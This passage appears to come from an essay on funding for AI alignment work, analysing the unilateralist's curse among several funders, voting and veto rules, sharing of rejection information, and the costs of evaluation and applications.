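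In their model, a project has a true value V, and each of N actors estimates it with an independent random error. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If V is negative, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(−V) is the probability that one actor's error is too small to make the project look good. The next table applies this formula to funders, measuring value in standard deviations of a funder's error.

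| Independent funders | Project worth −1 | Project worth −2 | Project worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 93% | 29% | 2% |

A few funders are unlikely to support an obviously terrible project. The risk of funding a harmful project is greatest when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. Major harms still matter, because a project that is three times as harmful as another, but also three times as hard to judge, is just as likely to be funded. Armstrong argues that extreme risks are especially hard to judge, because people have little data and must rely on theories that may differ widely.

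The table assumes independent errors. Correlation weakens the curse. If two funders' decisions on a project worth −1 had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 23% instead of 29%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks actors in this position to become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it:

- **Share evidence and reasoning.** This may settle the disagreement, although people can still disagree after a full discussion, and some information is dangerous to share.
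- **Raise the bar.** Each actor asks what the project would be worth if everyone else thought it was bad. In one version of the model, four actors should require an estimated value of at least 1 instead of 0.
- **Defer to a group decision.** Actors follow an existing rule or hold a majority vote. If neither is possible, they act only if they think a majority would approve. They can continue to disagree with the group's opinion.

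Raising the bar would work if funders did it. With four funders and a bar of 1, the chance of funding a project worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance of funding a project worth +1 falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. But funders would have to know roughly how many others were considering the same project. In the laboratory experiment described earlier, people who could accept an image without their partner's agreement didn't become stricter.

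A majority vote does even better in the model. Five funders acting separately have a 58% chance of supporting a project worth −1, and a vote reduces this to 3%. However, voting on every grant would remove the main benefit of independent funders, because a strong applicant whom only one of them could recognise would be rejected. The case for voting is strongest for the few projects that could do serious harm.

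#### How exposed a few large funders are

Lewars accepts that the curse is a serious objection to creating more funders, and gives three replies. He expects fewer than fifteen large new funders, not hundreds. He argues that funders who compare notes are barely acting unilaterally, while a single dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He also says that none of the remedies in the original paper is to give one decision-maker all the power.

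The second reply is the best of the three. The table shows that fifteen is not a small number in this model, so the protection would have to come from funders sharing their assessments. Sharing also makes their judgments more alike, which reduces the benefit of having several funders.

The third reply isn't quite accurate, because Bostrom and colleagues do consider giving the decision to one person, using the tallest member of the group as a deliberately arbitrary example. This rule removes the bias towards action, since a single funder has a 16% chance of supporting a project worth −1 however many other funders there are. Bostrom and colleagues find the rule unattractive because nothing protects the group from that person's errors, which supports Lewars's broader point.

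#### Whether acting alone has mostly done good

Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who ignored the majority, which seems to count against their principle. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have balanced an older tendency to defer too much to authority.

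*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that this tendency remains strong and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress. People who want to stop a project should explain what specific harm it would do. One commenter proposes that people form their opinions separately but make important decisions together. That would suit funders, who could keep their own views of an applicant but agree not to fund certain dangerous projects alone.

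In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also warn that conformity could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. Alignment funders could easily create this problem. If they weighted votes by money, Coefficient would have a majority on its own. If each funder had one vote, the result would depend on which organisations counted as funders.

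### How good the best grants are, and how bad the worst

Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Linch that the importance of adverse selection depends on what a funder is trying to do. A university wants every student in a class to be good, but an investor in very young companies can accept 99 failures to find one company that returns a thousand times the investment. Chen thought grantmaking for the long-term future was closer to this kind of investing. A commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do much more damage.

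Chen answered with two possible sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth about zero. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. He thought funding widely would do well in the first case and careful filtering would matter much more in the second.

The table shows a test of this using the acceptance rates from the example, where each funder has a 60% chance of accepting an outstanding project and a 10% chance of accepting a harmful one. The figures leave out the cost of grants and evaluation.

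| Arrangement | One at +1,000, four at −100 | Two at +1,000, three at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund everyone | +600 | −1,000 |
| One funder | +560 | +900 |
| Two funders | +764 | +1,110 |
| Three funders | +828 | +1,059 |
| Four funders | +837 | +917 |
| Five funders | +826 | +751 |

In the first case, a single funder does slightly worse than one that funds everyone. Even a filter that stopped all four harmful projects would have to accept the outstanding one more than 60% of the time to be worth using. In the second case, funding everyone is disastrous, but a second funder still helps. A third makes things worse, because it is more likely to fund a harmful project the others rejected than an outstanding one they missed.

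Chen also believes that the best projects often don't look especially good at first. His example was his own company, Manifold, which ACX Grants supported after the start-up programme Y Combinator turned it down. One success chosen by its founder can't show how common such cases are. If each funder had only a 20% chance of accepting the outstanding project in the first case, one funder would produce an average value of 160, compared with 600 for funding everyone. Nobody has measured which of the two distributions is closer to alignment funding, and harmful projects may be harder to count than successful ones.

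### Telling other funders about a rejection

If the first funder tells others about its rejections, they can avoid some weak projects but may also repeat its mistakes. In the earlier calculation, a second funder that raised its bar after hearing about a rejection avoided 53 weak grants but also missed 8 strong ones. Raising the bar is worthwhile only if the gain from a strong grant is less than about six times the loss from a weak one.

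Applicants may also be less willing to try again if the second funder knows about their rejection. Someone who doesn't know whether her proposal is strong has a 15% chance with the first funder. If the second funder doesn't know she was rejected, her chance there is 12%, so trying again is almost as worthwhile as applying the first time. If it does know, her chance is only 5%, and she may decide not to apply.

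Italy's public credit register shows banks whether other lenders rejected a firm in the previous six months. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene (2014), in *Sharing information on lending decisions*, compared these visible rejections with older ones that only the researchers could see. Firms with visible rejections were less likely to keep looking for a loan, but those that did were more likely to get one, on average, perhaps because persistence suggested confidence in the project.

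Earlier rejections did count against opaque firms, those that banks found hard to assess. An independent researcher with no publications or well-known referees is in a similar position, so sharing rejections could hurt newcomers most. Albertazzi and colleagues note that good firms may also have given up, so the higher success rate among firms that persisted doesn't show that the system worked well.

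#### Sharing facts, scores or verdicts

Funders can share some information about applicants without publishing a list of rejections. The next table compares what the second funder would do given each kind of information. The row on facts assumes that the first funder has found a disqualifying problem, such as faked data, in a tenth of the weak applicants it rejected. The row on scores assumes that the second funder combines both funders' scores and makes as many weak grants as it would if it knew only the first funder's verdict.

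| What the second funder learns | Strong grants added | Weak grants added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 81 |
| Disqualifying facts | 24 | 73 |
| That the first funder rejected the applicant | 16 | 28 |
| The first funder's score | 20 | 28 |

Sharing facts prevents fewer weak grants than sharing verdicts, but it doesn't hurt strong applicants if the facts are correct. It may also be the best protection against harm, because serious problems with someone's conduct are what a second funder is least likely to find in a proposal. A false rumour could still do great damage, so the applicant should have a chance to respond.

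Sharing the score is better than sharing only the verdict because it lets the second funder distinguish someone who narrowly missed the bar from someone far below it. The calculation assumes that the first funder's assessment doesn't influence how the second funder reads the proposal, so the second funder could record its own score before opening the first funder's notes. If the two scores differed widely, the funders could discuss what each had seen. Keeping the original scores would also let them measure how often they disagreed.

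Funders could do this through private requests, which would avoid some of the problems Linch described with publishing rejections. The applicant could give permission on the application form, and the first funder would have to explain its decision only when another funder was seriously considering a grant. Information given to the first funder in confidence would still be a problem.

#### Vetoes for harmful projects

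Funders could also agree to let one another block grants that would cause specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues show that a veto creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. If any one of five funders could veto a project worth +1, the chance of at least one mistaken veto would be 58%.

Requiring more than one objection greatly reduces this risk. If it took two objections to block a project, the five funders would block one worth +1 only 18% of the time, and if it took three, 3% of the time. They would still block a project worth −1 more than 99% of the time with two objections and 97% of the time with three.

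These figures again assume that the funders' errors are independent. If all five distrust political advocacy for the same reason, they may all object to the same good project. The rule should therefore require objectors to describe the expected harm in writing, and "this probably won't work" shouldn't count. Including people other than the funders would also help. Bostrom and colleagues discuss extending the vote to everyone a decision affects, or to anyone competent to judge it. For a lobbying project, the funders could consult groups that already work with the same legislators.

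### Evaluation time, duplicate grants and applicants' time

Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and additional funders compete for them. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Linch wrote that the LTFF's managers all worked part-time, usually on top of demanding jobs. He thought they shouldn't spend long on most applications. A borderline project is usually close to the bar because it wouldn't matter much either way, so further investigation has little value unless the project could be either very good or very harmful. The same reasoning applies to a fund with one or two staff.

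If each evaluation takes two hours, the second funder in the example needs 1,700 hours for its 850 applications, about a year's work for one person. That comes to 71 hours for each strong grant, compared with 33 for the first funder and 155 for the third.

Linch thought that grantmakers often achieved more by finding talented people, suggesting projects to them or helping their best grantees than by evaluating more applications. If a new foundation hires someone away from Coefficient, the field has one more funder making decisions but the same number of grantmakers.

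A less experienced second funder would make more weak grants for each strong one. Suppose it accepts 50% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones. It then adds 20 strong grants and 162 weak ones, or about 8 weak grants for each strong one, compared with 3.4 for a funder as skilled as the first. It could still be worthwhile if it understood work that the first funder didn't, but independence alone might not be enough to justify adding it.

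Duplicate grants are easier to prevent. If both funders in the example considered all 1,000 applicants at the same time and paid everyone they accepted, 45 people would get two grants, and the duplicates would take up 15% of the money. A shared list of planned grants would prevent most of these duplicates without revealing who had been rejected.

Applicants also spend more time applying and waiting. If an application takes ten hours, the 850 people who apply to the second funder spend 8,500 hours in total, or about 354 hours for each additional strong grant. Shaffer adds that delay can itself worsen a borrower's situation. Similarly, a researcher who waits three months for each decision may run out of savings before she reaches the funder that would have accepted her.

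A common application form would save much of this time, especially if applicants could choose which funders received it. But every funder would read the same text, so if the researcher explained her idea badly, they might all misunderstand it in the same way. Separate applications would give her a chance to explain it better the second time.
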